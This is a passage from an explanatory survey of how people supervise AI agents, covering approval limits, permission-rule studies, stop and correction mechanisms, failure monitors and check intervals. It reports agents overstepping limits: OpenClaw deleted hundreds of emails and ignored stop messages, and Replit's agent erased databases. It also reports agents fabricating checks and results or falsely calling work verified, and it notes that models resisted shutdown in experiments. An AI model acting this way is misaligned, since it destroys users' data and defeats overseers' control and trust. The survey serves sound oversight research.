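When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, it does not usually interrupt the user. The agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task, so a false alarm often leads only to a retry. After three blocks in a row or twenty in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. Users cannot change either limit.

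The two limits address different problems. If false alarms occurred independently at the published rate of 0.4%, the chance of three in a row would be about one in 16 million, so a streak suggests a common cause. The agent may be repeatedly attempting something it shouldn't do, but according to Anthropic's documentation, the usual cause is that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, such as which servers belong to the company. The limit of twenty catches an agent that mixes forbidden attempts with harmless actions. It will also stop some harmless sessions, since false alarms alone would reach twenty in about 5,000 actions.

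Neither limit helps if the classifier lets a dangerous action through, because only blocked actions count towards them. Both also depend on someone being available to answer. If nobody was, the original version of auto mode ended the run. The current version refuses the action and lets the agent continue with the rest of its work.

### Rules that people set in advance

Users could avoid many interruptions by deciding in advance what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised the same simulated day of email, travel and errands, in which an agent proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, and the other 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading the user's bank transactions or posting publicly that the user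 was travelling.

Yan compared three permission designs:

- **Approval of every action:** the participant allowed or refused all 18.
- **Automated review:** a model allowed eight actions and sent ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach.
- **Rules set in advance:** the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Five harmless actions outside these categories ran automatically.

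| | Approval of every action | Automated review | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average approval prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average time spent, including setup | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Rules set in advance blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than requiring approval for every action (95% interval 8 to 32) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3 to 26). Only the 20-point difference remained statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

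The rules had little effect because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "ask" rules led to prompts for 199 overreaching actions, and participants approved 133 of them. Only 15 overreaching actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Some participants had said before the simulation that the agent should never do a particular thing, but then chose "ask" for its category. When prompted, they approved 24 of 56 such actions.

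It is less clear why people with rules approved more often when the prompt appeared. Selection could explain part of the difference, since participants who chose "never" blocked those actions without seeing a prompt, so the people who answered prompts were more permissive. But selection can't explain the lower blocking overall, because the 40% figure includes everything the "never" rules stopped. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel protected. Yan did not test this, though participants reported feeling in control under all three designs.

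Overreach in this study was also not always harmful. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most people in every group approved, quite possibly because they were happy for the agent to make it. The pattern holds without that call, with approval rates of 32% in the group whose approval was required for every action, 40% in the automated review group and 61% in the rules group.

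The experiment lasted about eleven minutes and did not involve anyone's real money or messages. Yan added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, though the result was similar without them. The four categories were broad, and in three of them a "never" rule would have blocked required actions as well as overreach. In the fourth, private information, every action was overreach, so "never" would not have blocked any required actions. Still, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask" for that category, but they could not have known that no legitimate request would come.

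The middle option, "ask," is less cautious than it looks because it only postpones the decision to a moment when the user is busy with something else. Yan suggests that interfaces show in advance how many prompts an "ask" rule is likely to create, and use repeated answers to propose narrower rules. For example, after the user approves several messages to the same colleague, the system could offer to allow messages to that person and keep asking about new recipients.

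A narrower rule still needs a program to identify the actions it covers. Yan built one that sorts tools into categories from their descriptions. In a test of simulated "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools a rule should have blocked and wrongly stopped 4% of others. Sending the uncertain cases to the user cut misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%, so written rules involve the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as a risk score.

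### When the agent asks

An agent's question is a useful alert only if the agent asks more often when it needs to. The agent could in principle be the best judge of when to ask, since it has the most information about what it is doing. But Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, studied models that often ask when the answer is already available to them. In one example, a user tells the agent to ship the draft addressed to Sam, and the agent asks which draft the user means even though only one is addressed to Sam.

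The models asked needless questions like this on 82–93% of unambiguous requests, except for Phi-4, at about 36%. These rates are not typical of agents, because the study used small open models in a toy workspace with three items and selected models that over-asked. The more useful finding is that in four of the five model families, the researchers could read from the model's internal activity that the request was clear, yet the model asked anyway. Better detection of ambiguity would not have helped those models, because they already had the information.

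An instruction in the prompt increased the burden on the supervisor. The successful method compared two internal signals, one for whether the request was clear and one for whether the model was about to ask a question, and pushed the model towards acting if they conflicted. This removed most of the simulated burden and preserved the legitimate questions. Users of commercial agents can't do this themselves because it requires access to the model's internals.

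Other models ask too rarely. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, and told them how accurate a simple prediction rule had been in similar cases. They estimated the accuracy at which each model switched from passing the decision to a person to acting on its own. GPT-5-mini switched at about 53% and the smaller GPT-5-nano at 91%. If a mistake is four times as bad as asking, a model should switch at 75%, so GPT-5-mini would act too readily and GPT-5-nano would ask too often.

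After training to work out the expected loss step by step, a small model made the right choice almost every time, even on a type of decision it had not seen in training. But the researchers had supplied the model's accuracy figure. Without it, the model made up its own estimates and was right about 84% of the time. It is easy to teach an agent to calculate when to ask, but in real work it usually isn't told how likely it is to be wrong.

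### How much review a reliability target requires

An agent's confidence may be a poor guide, so an organisation has to measure how well it works before relying on it. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for doing this, called READY. It takes the reliability the organisation needs and finds the smallest share of cases that people must review to reach it.

Their example uses 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. The agent investigates, gives a verdict and states its confidence. The system accepts the verdict if the confidence is above a threshold and sends it to a person otherwise. If *c* is the share it accepts, *a* the accuracy of those verdicts and *h* the share of reviewed cases that end up correct, then:

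reliability = *ca* + (1 − *c*)*h*

The researchers chose the threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. An agent qualified only if the lower end of its confidence interval on the test half reached the target, which made it harder to qualify by luck. One agent, GLM-5.2, scored 76.2% against a target of 76% with people reviewing only 11% of cases, but it failed to qualify because its lower bound was 72.5%.

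Two systems with almost the same accuracy needed quite different amounts of human review. On the first half of the cases, GPT-5.4 alone was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 alone 72.5%. To meet the 76% target, GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones, so people reviewed fewer cases that were already correct. Gemini-3.1-Pro gave only five different confidence values across all its answers, too few to set a useful threshold, and met the target only if people reviewed every case.

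The researchers point out that comparisons at a single target are noisy. Qwen-3.7-Plus was as accurate as MiniMax-M3 and its confidence was more informative, but it needed nearly twice as much review because its nearest available threshold overshot the target by 11 points.

A more serious limitation is that no person reviewed any cases, so the researchers assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end up correct. This assumption matters little for Sonnet 5, whose policy would still qualify if reviewers were right only 68% of the time, but GPT-5.4's policy needs them to be right at least 80.5% of the time. The cases that reach a reviewer are the ones the agent was least sure of, and people may find them harder too.

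The assumption also meant that no combination of agent and reviewer in the study could exceed 90% accuracy, because the reviewers were more accurate than the agents. For a target of 85%, people had to review more than 90% of cases for every system. This is partly because the method chooses its threshold by aiming five points above the target, which in this case was the 90% ceiling.

READY's calculation is simplest for work that a person can check after the agent has finished. READY could test many thresholds on the same saved runs because sending a finished verdict to a reviewer doesn't change how the agent reached it. When an alert interrupts an agent mid-task, the supervisor's answer changes what the agent does next, so each alert policy needs new runs or a simulation.

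## What can the supervisor do when something looks wrong?

Suppose the supervisor sees the agent list the remote branches and suspects that it will delete some of them. The supervisor can do anything from typing a quick message to shutting the agent down. These responses differ in what the agent receives and in what happens to work it has already begun.

### Correcting and refusing

The lightest response is to send a correction, such as "only the branches on my laptop", while the agent works. The program adds it to the prompt as a new user message, but the model doesn't see it until the program next queries the model. Claude Code holds the correction until the running tool calls finish, according to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*. GitHub's Copilot holds it until the next request to the model, according to GitHub's *Steering and queueing*.

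OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering* warns developers that a correction does not undo earlier actions or cancel tools that have already started. An "accepted" notice means only that the message is in a queue, and it may be lost if the connection drops. Corrections work well for changing the style of a report, but they are the wrong choice when the next action could be irreversible. For example, if the model has already requested the deletion of some branches, the correction will reach it after they are gone.

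If the deletion is waiting for approval, the supervisor can refuse it and give a reason. The deletion then doesn't run, and the results of earlier actions stay in place. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, the model receives the reason and can change its approach. A reason such as "Leave the server alone" rules out deleting any remote branches. Without one, the model has to infer what was wrong and might propose deleting a shorter list of them.

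A refusal blocks one action but leaves the agent's goal unchanged. If the agent is following instructions planted by an attacker, it may try another way to carry them out, so the supervisor should end the run. In Letta, another agent toolkit, a refusal can also end the agent's current turn.

### Editing the plan, replacing an action and taking over

The supervisor can edit the plan, which can change many future actions at once. The agent receives a revised list of steps, which might include "delete only local branches whose work is already in the main code", and keeps the results of the steps it has completed. Editing the plan is the wrong choice when the plan was sound but the agent isn't following it. Agents often abandon planned steps, as they did in the coding sessions described earlier.

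Sometimes the agent made the mistake several steps earlier. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents, who found the available corrections too coarse. Letting the agent continue risked spreading the error, while restarting threw away good work. The researchers' tool, VibeTrace, lets the user go back to any earlier action and continue in a new direction, keeping the work done up to that point. In the branch case, the user could return to the moment before the agent listed the remote branches, but this would help only before the deletion.

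In a test with 20 people, Yan and colleagues found that participants answered questions about agents' runs with 95% accuracy using VibeTrace's display, compared with 76% using ordinary logs. The test did not measure whether redirecting the agent led to better results.

The supervisor can also replace a single action. Anthropic's toolkit lets a person approve an action with changed input, so the supervisor could swap the remote deletion for a command that deletes local branches. The program runs the new command and the agent receives its result. But unless someone explains the change, the agent may still treat the remote branches as part of the task and try to delete them again later. Replacement is also a poor choice when the supervisor is unsure of the right action, because a bad replacement can make the outcome worse.

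Taking over means doing the work by hand. In Magentic-UI, for example, the user can take control of the agent's browser and later hand it back. The supervisor starts from the agent's half-finished work. When the agent resumes, it needs to list the branches again because its earlier list is out of date. Taking over suits a delicate step that the supervisor knows how to do, but not a long repetitive job or a user who delegated the work because they don't know Git.

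### Pausing, stopping and undoing

An approval prompt is a common form of pause. Anthropic's toolkit holds the agent until the person answers, however long that takes. In the meantime the agent receives nothing and its half-finished work stays as it is, but other people carry on working. A colleague may add something to a branch the agent had classed as old, so the agent should check again before it resumes. Pausing is the wrong choice if the half-finished state is harmful, as when an agent has taken a website offline to update it.

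The supervisor can stop what the agent is doing. According to Anthropic, pressing Esc in Claude Code cancels the running tool call, and the agent waits for a new instruction. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, includes a case in which a user asked an agent to update a README file, but it began running installation commands instead. The user interrupted it and repeated the original request word for word.

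Stopping the branch deletion could leave it partly done. The command might already have removed four of ten branches, and cancelling it on the user's machine can't recall a request that the server has received, so the supervisor has to find out which branches are gone before giving any new instruction. If the agent were partway through restoring the branches, stopping it could be worse than letting it finish.

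The last option is to undo the damage. Claude Code saves copies of files before the agent edits them, and the user can restore the files, the conversation or both. Anthropic says this does not cover file changes made through shell commands, most edits by subagents (agents that the main agent starts to do part of the work), or changes to remote systems. Because the deleted branches were on a remote system, the supervisor needs Git or the hosting service to restore them.

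Restoring only the conversation could make things worse, because the agent would lose its record of the deletion while the branches stayed deleted. Undoing a change is also risky once colleagues have built on it, as the Git tests described earlier showed.

### Requests and enforced limits

A correction or an edited plan is a request, which works only if the model follows it. A refused approval or a missing permission is an enforced limit, because the surrounding software blocks the action regardless of what the model outputs. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026) makes a similar distinction between the action a model selects and the permission the system exercises. An instruction typed into the chat, such as "ask me before deleting anything", is only a request, even though it sounds like an approval prompt.

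Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had this problem in February 2026. She had connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her email and asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), she added "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent deleted more than 200 emails. She ordered it to stop by instant message, as screenshots she posted show (Krebs on Security, 2026), but it kept going. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote, adding that she had to run to her Mac mini.

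Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that Yue called this a "rookie mistake". The agent had performed well on a small test inbox, so she let it work on her real one. According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, Yue believes the larger inbox triggered compaction, in which the program replaces a long conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns that compaction in its own agent can lose detailed instructions from early in a conversation. If that happened to Yue's agent, the instruction to wait may no longer have been in its prompt when it began deleting.

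It is less clear why the messages from her phone failed. OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, a documentation page from May 2026, explains that a message sent during a run waits until the program has run the whole batch of tool calls the model requested. If the February version worked the same way, Yue's messages could have waited in a queue while a batch of deletions ran. Or the messages may have reached the model without stopping it.

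An enforced limit would have prevented the loss in either case. If the agent's account had been able to read email but not delete it, compaction could not have removed that restriction. Yan, whose experiment on permission rules appears in the previous section, also cites the incident as evidence that an instruction is not an enforced boundary. Yan's software sits between the agent and its tools and checks each call against the user's rules before passing it on. Such limits are less flexible than instructions. Yue wanted to delete some emails eventually, so she would have had to give the agent permission to delete them after reviewing its suggestions.

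### What a dependable stop requires

A dependable stop has to work without the model's cooperation, so the program that executes the tool calls, or the computer it runs on, must be able to end the run. The supervisor must be able to trigger this from wherever they are. Models have sometimes resisted shutdown in experiments, which is another reason not to send the command through the model. Codex, for example, has an interrupt command separate from ordinary messages. According to OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, the command requests cancellation, and the agent's turn then ends with the status "interrupted". The supervisor should wait for that status before assuming the agent has stopped.

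The stop must also reach everything the agent has started. In Claude Code, a command that runs past its time limit usually moves to the background and continues. Sessions can also run in the background with no terminal window attached, according to Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view*, so closing the window does not stop them. When the user presses Esc, Claude Code sends any messages the user had queued, and the agent may start work again on an old instruction. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes a coding assistant in which one message can reach several subagents working in parallel, though the message is only a request.

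Jobs that the agent set up may keep running and using its access after the agent is stopped. For example, if it scheduled a nightly clean-up job on the team's server, that job would keep deleting branches. Someone has to cancel the job or revoke the credentials it uses, such as a password or access key. Revoking credentials is easier if the agent has its own, because revoking a shared key also locks out colleagues.

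Finally, stopping the agent should leave the system in a safe state. Suppose an agent is moving ten branches to a new server. If it copies them all and checks the copies before deleting any originals, stopping it at any point loses nothing. But if it deletes each original before checking the copy, a stop at the wrong moment could leave only a damaged copy. Developers need to put the steps in a safe order in advance, because a supervisor rushing to prevent harm can't wait for a safe moment to stop the agent.

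### How well agents absorb corrections

Stopping the agent prevents further damage but doesn't complete the task. If the supervisor wants the agent to continue, the agent has to take in a correction and change what it is doing. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested this on 165 web tasks, such as shopping and finding routes on a map. They rewrote each request so that it lacked a detail, contained an error or included an unwanted condition. They sent the correction partway through, by default once the agent had taken 60% as many actions as in an uninterrupted run.

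Claude Opus 4.5, the best of six models, completed 55% of the tasks when a correction added a missing detail, and only 13% when it never received the detail. The weakest, Mistral Large 3, completed about 23% with the correction. Most successes came within ten actions of the correction. Corrections seldom did harm, since each model failed only one to five tasks that it had completed without the added detail.

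These models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better. The comparison runs also never received the missing information, so the study doesn't show how many tasks the models would have failed even if the request had been complete from the start.

In one failed run, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the trip would start at a place called Randyland. The agent left the old starting point in the map's form and reported times for the wrong route. Zou and colleagues note that an agent can make this mistake even after acknowledging the update. In the branch case, the agent might agree to leave the remote branches alone and then run a command built from its earlier list. The supervisor should therefore check the agent's next action as well as its reply.

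### Can one changed action save a run?

Agents sometimes recover from their own mistakes, so a run that succeeds after an intervention might have succeeded anyway. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) controls for this by replaying the same moment with and without the intervention. The agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop. In one kind of task, an agent must find the current compensation policy among outdated ones, calculate what a customer is owed for late deliveries and subtract earlier refunds.

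The test has three steps:

1. Restore the simulation to its exact state before a chosen action.
2. Run a replacement action, show the agent the result and let the same agent continue alone. Do this five times.
3. Restore the same state, run the agent's original action instead and again let it continue five times.

The difference is the causal repair:

causal repair = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

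In one failed run, the agent sent the customer an incomplete email. When a model replaced the email with a fuller one, the agent succeeded in five of five continuations, compared with one of five after the original email. The causal repair, which is the change in success rate, was therefore +80 percentage points. Another model instead changed the refund just before the email from €2.66 to €12.26. The agent then never succeeded, compared with three times in five with the original refund, so the causal repair was −60 points.

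All the supervisors in this study were models, not people. In the first part, 13 models each examined 62 runs that they knew had failed and chose one action to replace in each run. The agents had failed these tasks repeatedly, and seldom recovered when the researchers replayed an early action unchanged. The best model, Grok 4.7, achieved a causal repair of +51.3 points, with a 95% interval from 40 to 63. The ranking is uncertain because no difference between two models remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For five of the runs, no model found a repair.

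When the researchers picked a step at random and replayed the agent's original action as a control, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without this control, a useless diagnosis could have received credit for these recoveries.

In the second part, five models supervised the same 62 failed runs plus 25 successful ones, 87 in total. The supervisor saw each recorded run unfold without knowing how it would end. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, it could let the action proceed or, once per run, replace it. The net score is the average causal repair over all 87 runs, minus five points for each intervention.

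| Supervisor | Causal repair after the fact, 62 failures | Live causal repair, same 62 failures | Failing runs where it intervened | False alarms on 25 successful runs | Net live score, 87 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 | 59 | 2 | +29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | not tested | +43.5 | 62 | 3 | +27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 | 61 | 1 | +21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 | 62 | 8 | +19.7 |
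| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 | 62 | 3 | +18.1 |

The supervisors were much better at noticing trouble than at fixing it. They intervened in nearly every failing run, but raised the success rate by less than half. Most of the successful runs came from a stronger agent, so the supervisors might have been recognising its style. Canale and Soulis checked this by adding successful runs from the weaker agents, and found no sign that these runs drew more false alarms.

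The score understates one benefit of intervening, because it counts only completed tasks. Preventing a wrong refund earns no credit if the agent later fails for another reason. The study also removed or shortened any free text in the replacement action, so the supervisor could not explain the mistake to the agent. Refusing the action and telling the agent why might work better. The results may not apply to other settings, because they come from one simulation, and one small model produced 41 of the 62 failures.

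GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at repairing failures after the fact but the worst at preventing them live. Its causal repair was 14.5 points lower in the live test, with a 95% interval from 5 to 23 points. The other three models that took both showed no reliable difference between the tests.

Sol's live interventions often came early, and 81% of them made the agent read a document or record instead of correcting the pending action, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. After reading, the agent still had to make the later decision itself and could repeat its mistake. Waiting until the end did not solve the problem either, since Sol's causal repair after the fact fell from +45.2 to +28.1 points when it could change only the last action of each failed run.

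## How much time does a supervisor have?

The time a supervisor has to correct an agent's error depends on how the error spreads, when someone could first notice it, and whether it leads to irreversible harm.

### How one error spreads

Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still renamed. Only two of the agent's 98 actions changed anything outside the run, but everything after them relied on the false belief that Alex had received the question.

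Wang and colleagues named the ways errors persist or spread, and looked for each in the 95 failed runs described earlier. A run could show several of them. The table applies the main ones to the branch case.

| Dynamic | Meaning | In the branch case | Failed runs, out of 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated exposure | More steps give more chances for an error | Each new command could pick a wrong branch | 38 |
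| Contamination | The agent keeps a wrong result and reuses it | The list of remote branches stays in the prompt | 74 |
| Drift | The agent departs from a stated goal, plan or rule | It starts reorganising the repository | 36 |
| Cascade | One error affects several later events | The list leads to a deletion and a false report | 23 |
| External impact | Restoring the agent's own state leaves the effects in place | A colleague's branch is gone | 0 |

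No run had external impact because nearly all took place in closed test settings. The study therefore describes how errors progress towards real damage, but not the damage itself.

Even a small chance of error at each step makes an error likely over a long run, but agents often recover. If every step had an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance of a run without errors would fall below half at 69 steps. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that in 71% of 610 successful runs on command-line tasks, the agent had made and corrected at least one error.

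Wang and colleagues use a simple model of recovery from errors. Each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and each step after an error has a 5% chance of turning it into an irreversible failure. Without recovery, about 10% of runs get through 100 steps without such a failure. If each step after an error also has a 25% chance of removing it, more than 60% do. The probabilities are invented, but the model shows that a supervisor can prevent a lot of harm by removing errors quickly, even if they still occur.

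### Where errors enter and what could reach them

In the 88 runs from Wang and colleagues' main dataset, the original error came a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later. Across all 95 runs, the largest group of errors (42%) were wrong decisions by an agent that had adequate information. In another 26%, the agent made something up, such as a search result or a check it had never run.

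The trace often contained evidence against the agent's false belief before the failure. This happened in 68 runs, but agents acted on the evidence in only seven. One agent that was checking gyms noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

Wang and colleagues also judged which controls could have detected each error and reached what it affected. An independent judge that read the ignored evidence could have done so in 74% of runs, and a written statement of the goal, limits and acceptance criteria, fixed at the start, in 67%. Checking beliefs against the actual files or websites before acting could have done so in 43%, and human review in 33%. Restoring the agent's state from just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent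 would have repeated the error.

These percentages come from a language model's judgements of written records, and nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. They suggest that supervisors should give more attention to the goal and to contradictory evidence, and less to how to rewind the run.

### The intervention window

The intervention window is the time from the first visible sign of an error to its first irreversible effect. In that time, the supervisor has to notice the sign, understand it, decide what to do and stop the agent. If the irreversible effect comes before the sign, the window is negative, and even a perfectly attentive supervisor can't prevent the harm by watching.

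Zhao and colleagues describe an agent that had to build a website inside a Git repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then wrote every page in the wrong folder. The first error message, "not a git repository", appeared at step 23. A supervisor who noticed it then could still have fixed the mistake, because the files only had to be moved. But if the agent had emptied the wrong folder at step 10 to make room for the site, the error message would have appeared 13 steps after the irreversible deletion.

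A supervisor may have no time to stop an agent from deleting a database, because the command that first reveals the problem can also do the irreversible damage. Dhanorkar and colleagues list database erasures by software company Replit's coding agent among the irreversible errors that make human oversight a priority. Watching the agent can't prevent such a deletion, so the agent needs an enforced limit.

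A run can pass a point after which the agent won't recover by itself, even where nothing is irreversible. Zhao and colleagues marked three moments in 1,184 failed runs. A language model drafted the labels, and two people reviewed each one.

| Moment | Median step |
|---|---|
| The agent makes the error that decides the outcome | 7 |
| The agent never gets back on course after this point | about 12 |
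| The first outside sign of the error appears | about 16 |
| The run ends | 27 |

The time for recovery, measured within each run from the decisive error to the point of no recovery, had a median of one step. The medians in the table are five steps apart, but that difference is not the median gap within a run. There was no gap in 39% of runs and a gap of three steps or more in 44%. The agents used models from 2025, so agents with newer models may recover more often.

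Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured the point of no return in 47 failed attempts to fix software bugs. They restarted the agent many times from steps along each attempt and counted how often it succeeded. They placed the point of no return at the first step from which they could be confident that the agent's chance of success stayed below 15%.

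In one run, the agent was looking for the cause of a spacing bug. It succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations from the end of step 5. At step 6, it decided that another part of the program must handle the spacing and searched for that part. It succeeded in none of the 32 continuations from that point. The search command was harmless, so a supervisor watching for dangerous actions would have seen nothing wrong.

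Shen and colleagues' figures for each run suggest that external signs of failure often come too late for the agent to recover. The first explicit failure signal after the agent's first edit, such as a failing test, came after the point of no return in 24 of the 47 runs and before it in 16. The other seven runs had no such signal. In 23 runs, the agent passed the point of no return before changing any file.

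An agent that has only read files has done no damage, so a supervisor can still correct its diagnosis or start again and lose only a few minutes. Shen and colleagues tested restarts in 30 runs, at a point where their measurements favoured starting again. The fresh attempts succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. But measuring each run took about 331 continuations, so a supervisor can't use this method to find the right moment to restart during ordinary work.

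### Can a monitor see failure coming?

A cheaper monitor would have to recognise trouble from the trace alone. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening part of 600 runs, without the outcomes, and asked whether each had passed the point of no recovery. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it detected only 18% of the runs that had passed that point, or 29% when it also had the task's core requirements. It flagged fewer than 9% of failing runs before they reached that point.

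The requirements helped most with errors that look normal in isolation. In runs where the agent had ignored a stated requirement, detection rose from 3% to 22%. Problems with the computing environment usually produce visible trouble, so they were easier to detect, and their detection rate improved little. A human supervisor who knows exactly what the task requires probably has a similar advantage.

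The decisive step can be hard to identify even after reading the whole trace. Shen and colleagues asked four models to find the first mistake in the 47 failed runs, and only 7 of 188 answers named the step where the agent's chances of success fell most. The two newest models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, also reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. Requiring an exact match is a strict test, because in 30 of the 47 runs the agent's chances declined over many steps and no single drop accounted for half the loss. Still, the researchers calculated that if a supervisor restarted runs wherever a model reported a mistake, the overall success rate would fall slightly.

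*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from a different team, tests how early automatic detectors can predict failure by giving them the first 25%, 50% or 75% of each run, or the whole run. Its score is the chance that a detector ranks a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The researchers set 0.70 as the bar for a useful warning.

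On 376 software runs, a detector trained on features such as how steps depend on earlier ones scored 0.74 after a quarter of the run. A model that used only the size of the run scored higher, at 0.79, because failed runs in this dataset tended to be shorter. A supervisor can't use size in the same way, since nobody knows during a run when a quarter of it is over. On 660 runs from tau-bench, in which agents use tools while dealing with a simulated customer, no detector reached 0.70 at any point, including the end of the run. These detectors relied mainly on the size and structure of runs, and a model that reads the text might do better.

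In Zhao and colleagues' data, successful and failed runs produced error signals about equally often, but the agent responded to at least one before the point of no recovery in 92% of successful runs and only 37% of failed ones. Successful repairs took a median of five steps, and failed ones took twelve. An agent that ignores an error message, or is still repairing the same fault after ten steps, is probably worth checking.

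### How often to check

If monitors give so little warning, the supervisor can check at regular intervals without waiting for a sign. The best interval depends on three quantities:

- *c*, the cost of one check
- *h*, the rate at which errors arise per step
- *d*, the cost of each step the agent takes after an error, in wasted work or repairs

Suppose the supervisor checks every *n* steps. Checking then costs *c*/*n* per step. An error is about equally likely to arise anywhere between two checks, so on average it contaminates *n*/2 steps before the next check finds it. Errors therefore cost *hdn*/2 per step, which gives:

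total cost per step = *c*/*n* + *hdn*/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest where the two are equal:

*n* = √(2*c*/(*hd*))

If a check takes 2 minutes, errors arise in 1% of steps and each contaminated step wastes 1 minute, the best interval between checks is √(4/0.01) = 20 steps. Checks and errors together then take 0.20 minutes per step. Checking every 10 or every 40 steps raises this only to 0.25 minutes, so a rough estimate of the best interval is good enough. Checking every 5 steps raises it to about 0.43 minutes, and checking every 100 steps raises it to 0.52.

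The formula assumes that every check finds the error. If each check finds it only half the time, the average error contaminates 1.5*n* steps instead of 0.5*n*, and the best interval falls to about 12 steps. A supervisor who misses more should therefore check more often, even though the earlier result was that such a supervisor should receive fewer alerts. The results differ because an alert about one action gives the supervisor a single chance to catch the error, while a lasting error is still there at the next check. The extra checks don't help, though, if the supervisor shares the agent's false belief and overlooks the error every time.

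Errors also don't occur at a steady rate. Wang and colleagues cite results from an early coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Hard tasks may account for part of this drop, since they cause both the first failure and the next. Either way, the supervisor should check sooner after something goes wrong. The first check should also come early, because decisive errors occur early. A good moment is just before the agent's first edit, when it has formed its diagnosis but not yet acted on it.

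The formula fails for irreversible actions because their damage does not build up step by step. If an agent deletes the only copy of a database at step 7, even a check at step 8 is too late to save the data. The supervisor has to check such actions before they run, using the alert threshold derived earlier, and can use periodic checks for reversible work.

### Where people want to check

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) modeled the same trade-off in more detail. They first watched eight people use commercial agents. When the final result was wrong, participants usually went back to the start of the record, looked for the first bad step, told the agent how to fix it and waited for it to redo the rest. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but one said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself."

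The model assigns each step its own chance of success and counts the time the user spends finding the error and the agent spends redoing the work. It then chooses the checkpoints that minimize expected time. In an example with five actions, after the user confirms the first, the model schedules checks after the second and third and lets the last two run without a check between them.

Zhou and colleagues tested this with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person tried the scheduled checks and a single check at the end. The scheduled checks reduced completion time by 13.5% on average, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. The study compared the scheduled checks only with a check at the end, so it doesn't show that calculating when to check is better than checking every few steps. Zhou and colleagues also assume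 in their model that an agent never recovers from an error by itself, which makes frequent checks look more valuable than they are for agents that do recover.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that 68% of deployed agents ran at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% ran fewer than five. The study surveyed 306 practitioners and examined 20 cases in depth, according to *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026). With the costs used above, ten steps would be the best interval if errors occurred in 4% of steps.

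Probably few teams chose the number this way. In 16 of the 20 cases, developers had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance, so the handover to a person may have been part of the existing business process. The figures are also about a year old and cover many kinds of work. The coding sessions described earlier had a median of 59 tool calls, though the developer may have stepped in several times during a session.

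### How many agents can one person watch?

A supervisor who checks an agent only every 20 steps has time to watch others. Research on supervising robots uses a measure called fan-out to estimate how many. If an agent can work alone for a time *N*, called the neglect time, and each interaction with it takes a time *I*, then:

fan-out = *N*/*I* + 1

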